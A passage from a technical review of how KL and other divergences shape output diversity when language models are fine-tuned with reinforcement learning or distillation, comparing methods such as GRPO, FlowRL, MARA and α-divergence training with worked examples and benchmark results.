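One or two methods usually did best on every divergence, including those they weren't trained to minimize, and forward KL was seldom among them. In the single-word tasks, the models trained on the other divergences ended with a lower forward KL than the model trained to minimize it.

Go and colleagues attribute this to variance. Suppose the model samples two texts that it produces too rarely, one by a factor of 10 and the other by a factor of 1,000. Under forward KL, their shifted pseudo-rewards are 9 and 999, so the second text counts 111 times as much as the first. Under Jensen-Shannon, they are 1.7 and 6.2. A few chance samples can therefore determine the direction of a forward KL update. The gradient is correct on average, but each update relies on a single batch, and a different batch would have pushed the model in another direction.

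An experiment by Go and colleagues supports this explanation. They took a GPT-2 already fine-tuned on film reviews and trained it to return to the original GPT-2. Both networks had the same architecture, so some setting of the weights matched the target perfectly. Forward KL still did worse over three runs. It progressed slowly, its pseudo-rewards varied widely, and its total variation from the target even increased. This suggests that the network's limited capacity was not the only reason forward KL lost in the earlier comparison.

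With reverse KL, by contrast, entropy in the same experiment dropped sharply at first, then recovered as the model covered the rest of the target. The mode-seeking tendency of reverse KL thus appeared during training, even though the optimum covered every mode. Stopping training during the drop would have produced a narrow model.

The researchers had tuned the training settings for the comparison on the forward KL version, which gave it an advantage over Jensen-Shannon. Larger batches reduced the variance of forward KL, but it still did worse than the other versions in a test with batches of 2,048 texts.

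Even so, the result counts against one way of estimating the forward KL gradient more than against forward KL as an objective. The large ratios arise because the samples come from the model, and samples from the target would need no weighting. The adaptive proposals of Khalifa and colleagues partly address this. To avoid storing a second copy of the model, Kruszewski and colleagues instead capped the pseudo-reward at 10 before averaging. Without the cap, training was unstable when α was about 0.5 or lower. Capping makes updates steadier, but the capped pseudo-reward no longer gives the exact gradient of the divergence.

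### When the target is another model

Distillation, in which a smaller student network learns to imitate a teacher, removes much of this sampling problem. The target is the teacher's next-token distribution, so summing over the vocabulary gives either KL divergence exactly for each token. Comparisons between forward and reverse KL then depend less on noisy pseudo-rewards.

Wu, Tao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* that neither forward nor reverse KL is really mode-seeking or mass-covering when distilling language models. They say those labels come from fitting a single bell curve to a target with several peaks, whereas a language model's next-token distribution is discrete and can have any shape. In their demonstration, both directions reached the target after 200 rounds of training. After fewer rounds,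 forward KL had fitted the most probable tokens better, and reverse KL the least probable ones.

Their demonstration gave the student enough freedom to match the target exactly, so the two directions had to agree at the end. In the two-symbol example, which is discrete and has no bell curves, the two directions still disagree because the model is restricted. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) likewise notes that the equivalence assumes a student with enough capacity and training that reaches the global optimum, which is rare with large models.

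The gradients that Wu and colleagues derive do explain why early stopping matters. In a model with one adjustable number per answer, forward KL raises each number at the rate p(x) − π(x). Reverse KL raises it at the rate

π(x) · [ log( p(x)/π(x) ) + KL(π‖p) ]

Under reverse KL, the factor π(x) makes recovery slow for an answer whose probability has fallen close to zero. In the four-answer example with β = 1, the tilted target gives A a probability of 0.267. If the model gives B 0.97 and each of the other three answers 0.01, forward KL raises A's logit at a rate of 0.257 and reverse KL at only 0.040, although both would eventually restore A's probability to 0.267.

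Zucchet and Linderman studied students that could not match their teachers. Their test model had to predict the next token in 2,048 different contexts with too few weights to fit them all. For forward KL they prove an exact rule. Once training has converged, and averaging over contexts,

entropy of the student = entropy of the teacher + KL(teacher‖student)

The two-symbol example follows the same rule. The uniform model over four strings has an entropy of 2 · ln 2, which is the sum of the target's entropy (ln 2) and the remaining forward KL (ln 2). The rule also applies to pretraining, which minimizes the forward KL from the distribution behind the training data. A converged model's entropy should therefore equal its training loss, and the two matched closely in the OLMo 2 models. By this account, a pretrained model's errors come more from giving probability to text that people would not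 write than from overconfidence in common text.

Reverse KL has no comparably simple rule. The student's entropy usually ended up lower than the teacher's, but it was higher when there were too many contexts to fit or the teacher's predictions were very spread out. "Mode-seeking" is therefore a tendency that depends on the task. As the measure moved from one KL direction to the other, the student's entropy changed smoothly early in training but abruptly at convergence, like the switch at the halfway measure in the two-symbol example.

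Zucchet and Linderman also varied the divergence separately from the source of the training texts. They distilled three larger Qwen3 models into one with 0.6 billion parameters, using texts written by either the student or the teacher. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it in every case. The source of the texts had an effect two to three times smaller. They could vary the two separately because they compared distributions token by token instead of over whole texts.

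Neither direction consistently gives better task performance. In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on recent news that was new to it reached 38% accuracy with forward KL and 11% with reverse KL. This would be expected if reverse KL is slow to raise the probability of answers that start with almost none. On a tool-use task where the model already had some skill, forward KL's lead was smaller, at 66% to 56%. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) reports the opposite order on a benchmark of agent tasks, with success rates of 49.2% for reverse KL, 45.3% for Jensen-Shannon and 43.0% for forward KL. The paper suggests that reverse KL may help there because it penalizes actions that are likely under the student but unlikely under the teacher.

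The ranking can also reverse as training continues. In *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026), a model distilled with reverse KL solved about 45% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with about 40% for one distilled with forward KL. Both models then went through reinforcement learning with GRPO. The reverse KL model, which started this stage with much lower entropy, fell to about 36%, while the forward KL model rose to about 45%.

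## Whether diversity is lost in the target or in the approximation

The comparisons of divergences concern how close training brings a model to a fixed target. A tuned model whose answers vary too little may have missed a varied target, or it may have reached a target with little variety. In the second case, training that matched the target more closely would only make the model's answers less varied.

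### Two roles for the KL divergence

KL divergence can measure how far a model π is from its target, or penalize π for moving away from the base model a. The two uses are easy to confuse in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, because maximizing reward while penalizing KL(π‖a) is equivalent to minimizing KL(π‖p), the reverse KL to the tilted distribution p.

Reversing the distance to the target leaves the target where it is, but reversing the penalty moves it. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, work out the optimum when the penalty is the forward divergence, KL(a‖π):

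p(x) = β · a(x) / (Λ − r(x))

The constant Λ is larger than every reward and makes the probabilities sum to 1. The formula is the same as for the ideal update described earlier, with the base model in place of the current policy. For the four answers, the two penalties create these targets:

| Answer | KL(π‖a), β = 0.1 | KL(π‖a), β = 0.01 | KL(a‖π), β = 0.1 | KL(a‖π), β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
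| A | near 0 | near 0 | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| B | 0.512 | 0.0003 | 0.275 | 0.030 |
| C | 0.256 | 0.0001 | 0.137 | 0.015 |
| D | 0.232 | 0.9996 | 0.543 | 0.951 |

Forward KL is called "mass-covering" because of how a limited model approximates a given target, but the term does not apply to the target that a forward KL penalty creates. At β = 0.1, the forward penalty's target gives D more than half the probability, and at β = 0.01 both targets give D nearly all of it.

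GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, except in trivial cases such as a constant reward, training with a forward penalty does not have the same gradient as minimizing the forward KL from any fixed target. They add that GRPO may have used a forward penalty by accident, because of how it estimates the divergence. In the revised abstract for the 2026 conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, they say that the penalty determines both the shape of the target and the divergence that training implicitly minimizes.

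### When the target itself is narrow

Dividing the tilted probability of one answer by that of another cancels Z. Taking logarithms then gives

log( p(x)/p(y) ) = log( a(x)/a(y) ) + ( r(x) − r(y) )/β

The first term is the base model's preference between the two answers, and the second is the reward gap divided by β. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, a gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by exp(100), or about 2.7 × 10⁴³. A perfect optimizer would then produce a model that gives essentially one answer.

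B and D are equally likely under the target when 0.1/β = ln 6, which gives β ≈ 0.056. The probabilities of B, C and D are then 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. At larger β, B is the most likely because it is common. At smaller β, D is the most likely, and it soon takes nearly all the probability as β falls. GX-Chen and colleagues tested a prediction of this kind in a simulation with 100 possible outputs, where a rarer group of outputs received a reward of 1.0 and a more common group received 0.75. The formula predicted that the preferred group would switch at β ≈ 0.132, and the trained policy did switch between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

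When rewards tie, the second term is zero, so B stays twice as probable as C at every β. If the base model made one correct answer a thousand times less likely than another, the target would too.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a theorem that seems to contradict this. It states that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse because the optimum gives every action a nonzero probability. The theorem is correct but guarantees very little. At β = 0.01 the target gives B a probability of about 0.0003, so a user would need about 3,700 samples on average to see it once.

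Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove a general version of the pessimistic result. Under a KL or Jensen-Shannon penalty of fixed strength, the optimum puts probability arbitrarily close to 1 on a single strategy when the gap between the best and second-best rewards is large enough relative to β. For a forward KL penalty, this follows directly from the formula for the target. Because Λ exceeds the highest reward, all the answers whose rewards are at least Δ below the highest have a combined probability below β/Δ. With β = 0.01 and a gap of 0.1, D must get at least 0.9.

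The theorem concerns strategies, by which Huang, Xu and Li mean groups of reasoning attempts that training strengthens or weakens together. Two correct answers can earn the same reward even when the strategies that produced them have different average rewards. Suppose one strategy succeeds 90% of the time and another 80%, and the model cannot tell in advance which attempts will succeed. The average rewards then differ by 0.1, and at β = 0.01 that difference multiplies the odds of the first strategy over the second by about 22,000.

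### Proposals to change the target

An earlier objection to the usual target concerns the base model's term in the log-ratio. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) imagine a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% another. In the standard statistical model of preferences, each answer's share is proportional to exp(r), so this split corresponds to a reward gap of 0.04. Plain reward maximization would always give the majority's answer. The tilted distribution with β = 1 would reproduce the split if the base model gave both answers equal probability. But if the base model favours the first answer nine to one, the tuned model gives it about 90% of the time.

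Other f-divergences do not remove this bias when used as penalties, because the base probability still multiplies each answer's weight. Xiao and colleagues therefore ask which term, added to the reward, would make the optimum proportional to exp(r(x)). They solve a differential equation and find that the term must be −log π(x), apart from terms that do not affect the optimum. They call this method preference matching. The average of −log π(x) over the model's samples is the entropy, so the method is equivalent to a KL penalty with β = 1 and a base model that gives every answer the same probability. The target probabilities for A, B, C and D are 0.11, 0.29, 0.29 and 0.32.

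This works for four answers but works poorly for text, because almost every string of tokens is nonsense and only the base model's probabilities had kept the tuned model from producing it. When Xiao and colleagues trained the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model this way, its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, reached 2,344, compared with about 7 under the ordinary KL penalty. Their practical version uses −log π(x) only for texts that the base model finds likely enough, and the KL penalty for the rest. For Llama-2-7B, the divergence between the tuned model's relative probabilities for two answers and the reward model's preferences fell from 2.23 to 1.57, which is still a large gap.

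GX-Chen and colleagues also remove the base model's preferences, but only among good answers. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), needs a threshold τ for what counts as good and an anchor z, the good answer that the base model finds most probable. Each answer with a reward of at least τ receives the new reward

r(z) + β · log( a(z)/a(x) )

Other answers keep their old rewards. In the formula for the tilted distribution, the new reward cancels a(x), so all the good answers become equally probable. In the example, with τ = 1 and β = 0.01, B is the anchor. C's reward rises from 1 to 1.007, D's falls from 1.1 to 1.018, and B, C and D each get a probability of one third.

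The method adds little computation, since in practice the anchor comes from the current batch, but it ignores any difference in quality above the threshold. D's extra 0.1 no longer counts, which is desirable only if it was noise. The target also spreads probability equally over good texts rather than good ideas. If one proof has a hundred acceptable wordings and another has ten, the first proof is ten times as likely under the target.

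GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on open-ended chat with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. On a separate reward model, its answers scored 1.45 with a reverse KL penalty and 1.60 with a forward one, compared with 1.32 for GRPO. MARA produced an average of 4.14 distinct kinds of answer with the reverse penalty and 4.62 with the forward one, compared with 3.96 for GRPO. The uncertainties were about 0.25, so only the forward version shows much sign of added variety. Variety measured by meaning did not improve. In a search for drug molecules, MARA found 4% to 12% more distinct high-scoring molecules than the baseline, but they were not more varied in broad structure.

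In a summary of their work, GX-Chen and colleagues write, "It's all just distribution matching." Their results support the practical advice behind this slogan, to work out the target distribution before attributing lost diversity to the optimizer, but they do not show that training reaches the target.

### When training misses a varied target

Kruszewski and colleagues start from tied rewards and attribute the loss of diversity to the approximation, specifically to the mode-seeking tendency of reverse KL. They agree with GX-Chen and colleagues that the target keeps correct answers in the base model's proportions. They count this as preserving diversity, whereas GX-Chen and colleagues count it as a failure to promote rare answers. In Kruszewski and colleagues' theorem-proving experiments, divergences closer to forward KL preserved more variety.

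When rewards are 0 and 1, the target makes no correct answer rarer than it was in the base model, because the tilted distribution multiplies the probability of every correct answer by exp(1/β)/Z, and Z cannot exceed exp(1/β). *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) cites studies in which tuned models, given many attempts, sometimes solved fewer problems than their base models. The target cannot cause such a decline, so either training did not reach the target or what the model learned did not carry over to new problems.

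Dymetman, who also worked on the theorem-proving study, gives an account of how training goes wrong. With right-or-wrong rewards, infinitely many distributions earn the maximum reward. As the weight β of a KL penalty approaches zero, the penalty selects one of them, the filtered model, which is the base model restricted to correct answers. The β needed for a given success rate depends on the base model. For a target that is correct 90% of the time, β must be about 0.23 if the base model is right 10% of the time, and about 0.45 if it is right half the time. Dymetman suggests choosing the desired success rate and calculating β from it.

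The trouble begins when the network cannot represent the filtered model. Suppose D's reward is 1, like B's and C's, and training can reach only two policies. One gives A 5% and divides the rest among B, C and D in the filtered proportions, while the other always answers B. Their divergences from the base model are 0.49 and 1.20, so their penalized rewards are

0.95 − 0.49 · β and 1 − 1.20 · β

The varied policy scores higher when β is above about 0.07, and the narrow policy of always answering B scores higher when β is below that. Lowering β past this threshold therefore brings the target closer to the varied filtered model but makes the narrow policy the better achievable choice.

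Dymetman demonstrates the effect with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, which count as correct if the first and last symbols match. The policy's choice of last symbol depends only on the middle one, so it cannot reproduce the filtered model. At β = 0.2 it puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, three of the nine correct sequences. At β = 0.1 it puts 97% on 000 alone.

Limited capacity could explain the drop from nine correct sequences to three, but not the drop from three to one. A policy that copies each symbol from the one before it is always correct, and it can produce all three repeated sequences in the base model's proportions. It diverges less from the base model than a policy that produces only 000, so its penalized reward is higher at any positive β. The gradient procedure must therefore not have reached the best policy available.

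Dymetman reports a similar failure with a policy that could represent the filtered model exactly. At small β, the early push towards correct answers made the policy collapse to almost a single output before it could approach the target. Starting from a solution found at moderate β greatly reduced the problem, which suggests lowering β in stages.

Switching to forward KL also has a drawback in this example, because the policy with the lowest forward KL from the filtered model is correct only 39% of the time, barely above the base model's 35%. A policy chosen to minimize total variation comes within 0.37 of a target that is always correct, so it must be correct at least 63% of the time. Developers who want both variety and accuracy may need a measure between the extremes, or a more capable network.

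### Training without a penalty

Many recipes for reasoning models set β to zero, so when several responses tie for the highest reward, the objective has no unique target distribution and the outcome depends on how training proceeds.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the effect of ordinary gradient steps. For a model with one adjustable number per answer, the odds between two answers change at the rate

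d/dt log( π(x)/π(y) ) = π(x) · (r(x) − J) − π(y) · (r(y) − J)

J is the current average reward. If x and y are both correct, their rewards exceed the average by the same amount, and the more probable answer becomes more probable relative to the other. This is why a single gradient step raised the ratio of B to C in the earlier example. If D's reward is again 1, following the exact gradient until 99% of answers are correct leaves B with about 88% of the correct answers, C with 9.5% and D with 2%. In the filtered model, their shares are 60%, 30% and 10%.

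(The paper's abstract describes the log odds as changing in proportion to the difference in reward. That would leave tied answers alone, whereas the theorem does not.)

The narrowing comes from combining expected reward with ordinary gradient steps. With a KL penalty, the optimum preserves the ratio of B to C. Even without one, the natural gradient described earlier preserves the ratio throughout and ends at the filtered model. Sinha and colleagues conclude that maximizing expected reward makes collapse inevitable, whatever the exploration strategy or KL penalty, but this is too strong and conflicts with the equivalence theorem.

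Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by its current probability. The model then settles on probabilities proportional to the rewards, which in the original example are 0 for A, 0.32 for B and C, and 0.35 for D. The scaled reward, r(x)/π(x), is the pseudo-reward of a distributional policy gradient with the reward itself as the energy-based model. The method therefore minimizes the forward KL from a target proportional to reward, although Sinha and colleagues present it as a correction to reward maximization. Adding a constant to every reward changes this target but not the tilted distribution. In the example, adding 1 would raise A's share of the target from 0 to 0.14.

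The method estimates the probabilities by counting how often each outcome occurs in a group of samples, so it needs a rule for when two answers are the same outcome. If every long text were treated as its own outcome, all the counts would be 1 and the scaling would change nothing.

The gains are large where outcomes are easy to compare. On HypoSpace, a benchmark in which models must propose many different hypotheses consistent with some data, the method recovered 44%, 90% and 61% of the valid hypotheses in three domains, compared with 16%, 32% and 10% for GRPO. FlowRL, which is also designed to match a distribution, did about as badly as GRPO, so having that objective was not enough by itself. In the first domain, the method's recovery ranged from 18% to 44% depending on the group size and the limit on small probabilities.

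The results for molecules are harder to interpret. On one task, the REINVENT baseline found about one molecule above the lower quality threshold in 5,000 evaluations, while inverse probability scaling found 1,478. But when GX-Chen and colleagues tested REINVENT with a reward of the same name, it needed only about 1,400 evaluations to find 100 such molecules. Differences in set-up may therefore account for much of inverse probability scaling's apparent advantage.

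### Which explanation applies

Much of the disagreement disappears once the assumptions are stated. If rewards are unequal and β is small, the target itself is narrow, and a better optimizer would only reach it sooner. If correct answers have tied rewards and β is positive, the target is as varied as the base model's correct answers, so any further narrowing must come from limited capacity or the path of training. If rewards are tied and β = 0, every distribution over the correct answers is optimal, so no single target can explain the loss of diversity.

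The target and the approximation can both reduce diversity in the same experiment. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters to pick 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across several KL weights and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single number. Most settled on 1, which the base model already favoured. The target contributed to this because it could not raise the probability of 2 relative to 1. But the target always gives 1 the higher probability, so it cannot explain the runs that settled on 2. Although the target was only part of the problem, changing it with MARA helped, and many runs then produced the two numbers almost equally often.

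## How the two approaches compare when training reasoning models

In reasoning tasks, losing variety matters mainly if it costs correct answers. Researchers check this by comparing a model's accuracy with one attempt and with many. Pass@1 is the probability that a single sampled answer is correct, averaged over a set of problems. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The standard estimate takes n answers to each problem, of which c are correct, and computes

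pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, so the fraction is the share of choices that contain no correct answer. If one of four answers is correct, three of the six possible pairs contain no correct answer, so pass@2 is 0.5.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Suppose half the problems in a test are easy and half are hard, and the base model solves the easy ones on 50% of attempts and the hard ones on 2%. Its pass@1 is 26%. With 256 attempts, it almost never misses an easy problem and solves a hard one with probability 99.4%, so its pass@256 is 99.7%. If training raises the success rate to 95% on easy problems and cuts it to zero on hard ones, pass@1 rises to 47.5% and pass@256 falls to 50%.

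On any single problem, pass@k depends only on the success rate, so giving the same correct proof every time doesn't lower it. Variety helps on new problems, where a model that always tries the same approach fails on every attempt if that approach doesn't work. As noted earlier, the filtered target (the base model restricted to correct answers) cannot cause a decline in pass@k, so the trade-off must come from how networks approximate that target and generalize to new problems.

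### Theorem proving with α-divergences

Kruszewski and colleagues measured the trade-off with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that writes proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a program can check. They used about 10,000 problems known to be solvable and held out 200 for testing. Their method approximates the filtered target using α-divergences, where α = 0 is forward KL and values near 1 approach reverse KL. Each training step works as follows:

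1. Sample four proofs for each of 128 problems, and check them with Lean.
2. Give each valid proof the score P(x) = a(x), its probability under the base model, and each invalid proof a score of 0.
3. Estimate the partition function Z for each problem as the average of P(x)/π(x) over its four proofs, with a minimum of 0.0001.
4. Compute u = P(x)/(Z · π(x)) for each proof, and give it the pseudo-reward u^(1−α) − 1, capped at 10.
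5. Subtract the average pseudo-reward of the other three proofs, and take a policy gradient step.

Suppose two of the four proofs are valid, and their ratios a(x)/π(x) are 1 and 0.2. The estimate of Z is 0.3, so u is 3.33 for the first valid proof and 0.67 for the second. With α = 0.25, their pseudo-rewards are 1.47 and −0.26, and the failed proofs get −1. The update strongly favours the first valid proof, whose probability under the model is too low relative to the target. With α = 0.999, both valid proofs get almost exactly 0, and the method is close to plain REINFORCE.

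Estimating Z from four samples is crude, but a more careful estimate from 128 samples of the base model gave no clear advantage.

A theorem in the same paper shows what α controls. Let s be the share of the model's answers that are correct, and π₊ the model restricted to those answers. For α between 0 and 1,

D_α(π‖p) = (1 − s^α) / (α(1 − α)) + s^α · D_α(π₊‖p)

The first term penalizes wrong answers, and the second penalizes wrong proportions among the correct ones. As α approaches 1, the first term grows without limit for any model that makes mistakes, while the second stays finite.

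In the four-answer example, the base model is right half the time and gives the correct answers in the target proportions. A narrow model is right 95% of the time, but 98% of its correct answers are B, 1% are C, and 1% are D. Under forward KL, the base model is closer to the target, with a divergence of 0.69 against 1.01 for the narrow model. With α = 0.9, the narrow model is much closer, at 0.93 against 5.16 for the base model.

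The results on the 200 held-out problems follow this pattern.

| Training | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.3 | 86.5 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0 | 81.0 |
| GRPO, KL penalty with β = 0.1 | 60.7 | 87.0 |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely correct proofs | 67.7 | 86.0 |
| GRPO rewarded for pass@k | 55.9 | 87.5 |
| α = 0 | 61.8 | 88.0 |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 |
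| α = 0.96 | 69.6 | 86.0 |
| α = 0.97 | 70.3 | 81.5 |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7 | 81.5 |

GRPO without a penalty gained almost 15 points in pass@1, but the base model caught up at about 16 attempts and solved 11 more problems with 256. No method was best at both one attempt and 256 attempts. Kruszewski and colleagues describe the results as a frontier along which a developer can trade accuracy on one attempt for success over many by choosing α.

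Matching a distribution clearly preserved more than unpenalized GRPO did, but it is less clear that it preserved more than reward maximization could. With a KL penalty, GRPO came within 1.3 points of α = 0.25 on pass@1 and within three problems on pass@256. The bonus for unlikely proofs, which is a change to the reward, did about as well as α = 0.9. The strongest evidence for the new method is the result at α = 0.96, which beat the bonus by two points on pass@1 and equaled it on pass@256. But at α = 0.97, pass@256 was 4.5 points lower. Such a small change in α should hardly matter, so the drop suggests that differences of several problems can arise by chance.

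Kruszewski and colleagues also tracked individual problems. Training with GRPO or α = 0.999 made many medium-difficulty problems easy, meaning the model solved them on at least 80% of attempts. It also made many hard problems unsolvable, meaning all 256 attempts failed. With α = 0.25 or the KL penalty, fewer problems became easy and only three became unsolvable. GRPO also reduced the variety of proofs more than α = 0.25 did. The entropy of lemma choice was 4.14 for the base model, 3.87 for α = 0.25 and 2.60 for GRPO. On one problem, GRPO produced 16 identical proofs.

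They acknowledge that the evidence comes mainly from one task and one base model. They also leave open whether α matters because of the path training takes or because a limited network has a different optimum for each divergence. They suggest testing this by raising α gradually. If the final model kept the extra variety, the path would explain at least part of the effect.

### FlowRL and GFlowRL

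Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, present their method as a shift from maximizing reward to matching its whole distribution. They adapted it from generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which learn to build objects such as molecules with probability proportional to a reward. For each sampled answer, training reduces the square of a residual:

( log Z + log π(x) − log a(x) − r(x)/β )²

This loss is called trajectory balance. It is zero for every answer only if π is the tilted distribution and Z is its partition function. A small extra network learns to predict log Z from the prompt.

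In the four-answer example with β = 1, log Z is 0.628. If π is still the base model, the residuals are 0.628 for A, −0.372 for B and C, and −0.472 for D. Training lowers the probability of answers with positive residuals and raises the probability of those with negative residuals, so it moves probability from A to the others.

When Z is fixed, the gradient for one sample is twice the residual times ∇log π(x). Its average over the policy's own samples is exactly twice the gradient of the reverse KL, KL(π‖p). FlowRL's basic update therefore points, on average, in the same direction as the update in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Zhu and colleagues say they minimize reverse KL because they can sample from the policy but not from the target.

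FlowRL makes two practical changes that alter the target. Reasoning answers can run to thousands of tokens, so it divides both log probabilities by the answer's length to keep the gradients manageable. It also rescales the rewards within each group of answers to have mean zero and standard deviation one. If every answer has L tokens, the loss is now zero when π(x) is proportional to a(x) · exp(L · r(x)/β), where r is the rescaled reward. FlowRL sets 1/β to 15, so for 1,000-token answers the exponent is 15,000 times the rescaled reward. When rewards only mark answers right or wrong, this target is practically the same as the filtered target. It is far steeper than the target Zhu and colleagues describe, in which probability follows exp(r(x)/β).

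Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics and averaged accuracy over six benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem. With 7 billion parameters, FlowRL scored 35.6%, compared with 32.5% for GRPO and 32.0% for PPO. With 32 billion, FlowRL scored 48.4%, GRPO 38.3% and PPO 43.3%. FlowRL did worse than GRPO on one benchmark, AMC 2023, at both sizes. GPT-4o-mini rated the diversity of the solutions, and FlowRL scored nearly twice as high as PPO, the highest-scoring baseline on this measure.

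FlowRL's 10-point lead over GRPO at 32 billion parameters may partly reflect a weak baseline, since GRPO training lowered the model's accuracy on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, from 27% to 19%. Implementation details also had large effects. At 7 billion parameters, removing the correction for samples drawn from a slightly older version of the policy lowered FlowRL's score from 35.6% to 26.7%, a drop almost three times its lead over GRPO at that size.

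On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, FlowRL led GRPO by 4.7 points on single-attempt accuracy and by 4.0 points on pass@16, the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts. If FlowRL succeeded because it preserved variety, its lead should have grown with more attempts.

*GFlowRL*, from a Microsoft team that includes two of FlowRL's authors, identifies the learned partition function Z as FlowRL's main weakness. Training lasts only a few hundred steps, too few for a new network to learn Z. When the team replaced the network's output with random numbers, average accuracy was 36.2%, slightly above the original 35.6%. The team concludes that FlowRL's gains cannot come from normalizing the target. The random numbers did no harm because log Z is only a baseline when training uses samples from the current policy, so its value does not change the average gradient.

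A bad baseline can still make training unstable. In a FlowRL run of 421 steps, 55 steps had gradient norms above a million. GFlowRL drops the extra network and instead estimates log Z by averaging r(x)/β + log a(x) − log π(x) over the answers already sampled for each prompt. For samples from the current policy, the expected value of this average is log Z − KL(π‖p), which equals log Z only when the policy matches the target. Because the average serves as a baseline, this error does not change the direction of the average update. GFlowRL also limits how far any one answer's residual can move the policy.

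GFlowRL scored 40.9% on the six mathematics benchmarks at 7 billion parameters, 8.4 points above GRPO. Without the limit on residuals it scored 37.0%, so nearly half of its lead depended on that limit. The GRPO and PPO scores in the GFlowRL paper are identical, to two decimal places, to those Zhu and colleagues published, so the comparison adds no new evidence about how well GRPO or PPO can do.

### Moving from reverse KL towards forward KL

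FlowRL minimizes reverse KL, as Zhu and colleagues state. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Mode Collapse* that it therefore remains prone to mode-seeking. Their alternative aims to approximate forward KL within each group of sampled answers. It gives each answer a target share proportional to exp(r(x)/β) and computes a second set of shares from the policy's log probabilities. Training reduces the squared differences between the two sets, which keeps the gradients bounded, and also uses the ordinary GRPO loss.

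This covers only answers that the policy has just sampled. If the policy no longer produces a correct approach, that approach never enters a group and gets no target share. The paper also argues that a matching term with enough weight would make the policy sample answers in proportion to exp(r(x)/β). But the paper divides log probabilities by length, as FlowRL does, so for answers of equal length L the policy would instead sample in proportion to exp(L · r(x)/β).

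Li, Li and colleagues tested the method on optimization problems that have many valid solutions but few close to the best, such as finding a short route through several cities. They scored each valid solution against one from a conventional solver and gave invalid solutions zero. On problems with pictures, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.1% with their method, 38.4% with GRPO and 38.9% with FlowRL. On six mathematics benchmarks, a different 7-billion-parameter model scored 44.5% with their method, 42.5% with GRPO and 40.2% with FlowRL.

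An ablation weakens the claim that distribution matching produced these gains. On the picture problems, the matching term without the GRPO loss scored 38.5%, almost the same as GRPO's 38.4%, and only the combination did better. The combined method also had lower entropy than GRPO during training, which the paper calls "structured diversity". Lower entropy is weak evidence that the better solutions came from keeping more options open.

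In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) change the usual penalty for moving away from the base model, rather than the distance to a target. Their penalty uses forward KL or Jensen-Shannon divergence. Reducing the forward KL penalty, KL(a‖π), raises the policy's log probability on samples from the base model, so training keeps rehearsing what the model could already do. With models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, they report higher pass@1 and pass@k than GRPO on mathematics and database queries, and less forgetting of other skills.

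With right-or-wrong rewards, the usual penalty and the forward penalty both have optima that keep correct answers in the same proportions as in the base model. The forward penalty's advantage must therefore come from how training approximates the optimum. The most likely source is rehearsal on the base model's samples, which can include approaches that the network's own samples no longer contain. This supports using samples from the base model more than it supports any particular target distribution.

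Some of the narrowing that researchers attribute to reverse KL may come from code that does not follow its gradient. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that GRPO usually penalizes each token only for its own departure from the base model. An early token also changes which later tokens are likely, and therefore how large the later penalties will be. The correct gradient includes those later penalties, so their method adds up the log ratios from each token to the end of the answer. In their main large-model experiment, this corrected reverse KL penalty gave higher pass@16 and entropy than the usual version.

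The largest reported gains for distribution matching come from diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens in any order instead of writing from left to right. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization*, trained such models by minimizing forward KL to the tilted distribution. The models' accuracy was up to 39.6 percentage points higher than with earlier reinforcement learning methods. But the probability of a whole answer is hard to compute for these models, and the earlier methods relied on rough approximations of it. The new loss avoids some of those approximations, so distribution matching alone may not explain the whole gain.

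### Controlling the mix of answers

A developer may want a model to give solutions in several languages in fixed proportions, which improving accuracy does not achieve. Kulkarni and colleagues designed MaD-RL for goals like this. It samples a group of answers to one prompt, sorts them into categories and calculates each category's share. It then rewards each answer according to how its category's share compares with the target, so the reward depends on the whole group.

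Suppose the target is 20% for each of five languages, and a group of 16 answers has eight in Chinese and one in Hindi. The four versions of the method give these rewards:

| Distance from target | Each Chinese answer | The Hindi answer |
|---|---|---|
| Squared difference | −0.30 | 0.14 |
| Forward KL | −0.60 | 2.20 |
| Reverse KL | −0.92 | 1.16 |
| Jensen-Shannon | −0.18 | 0.37 |

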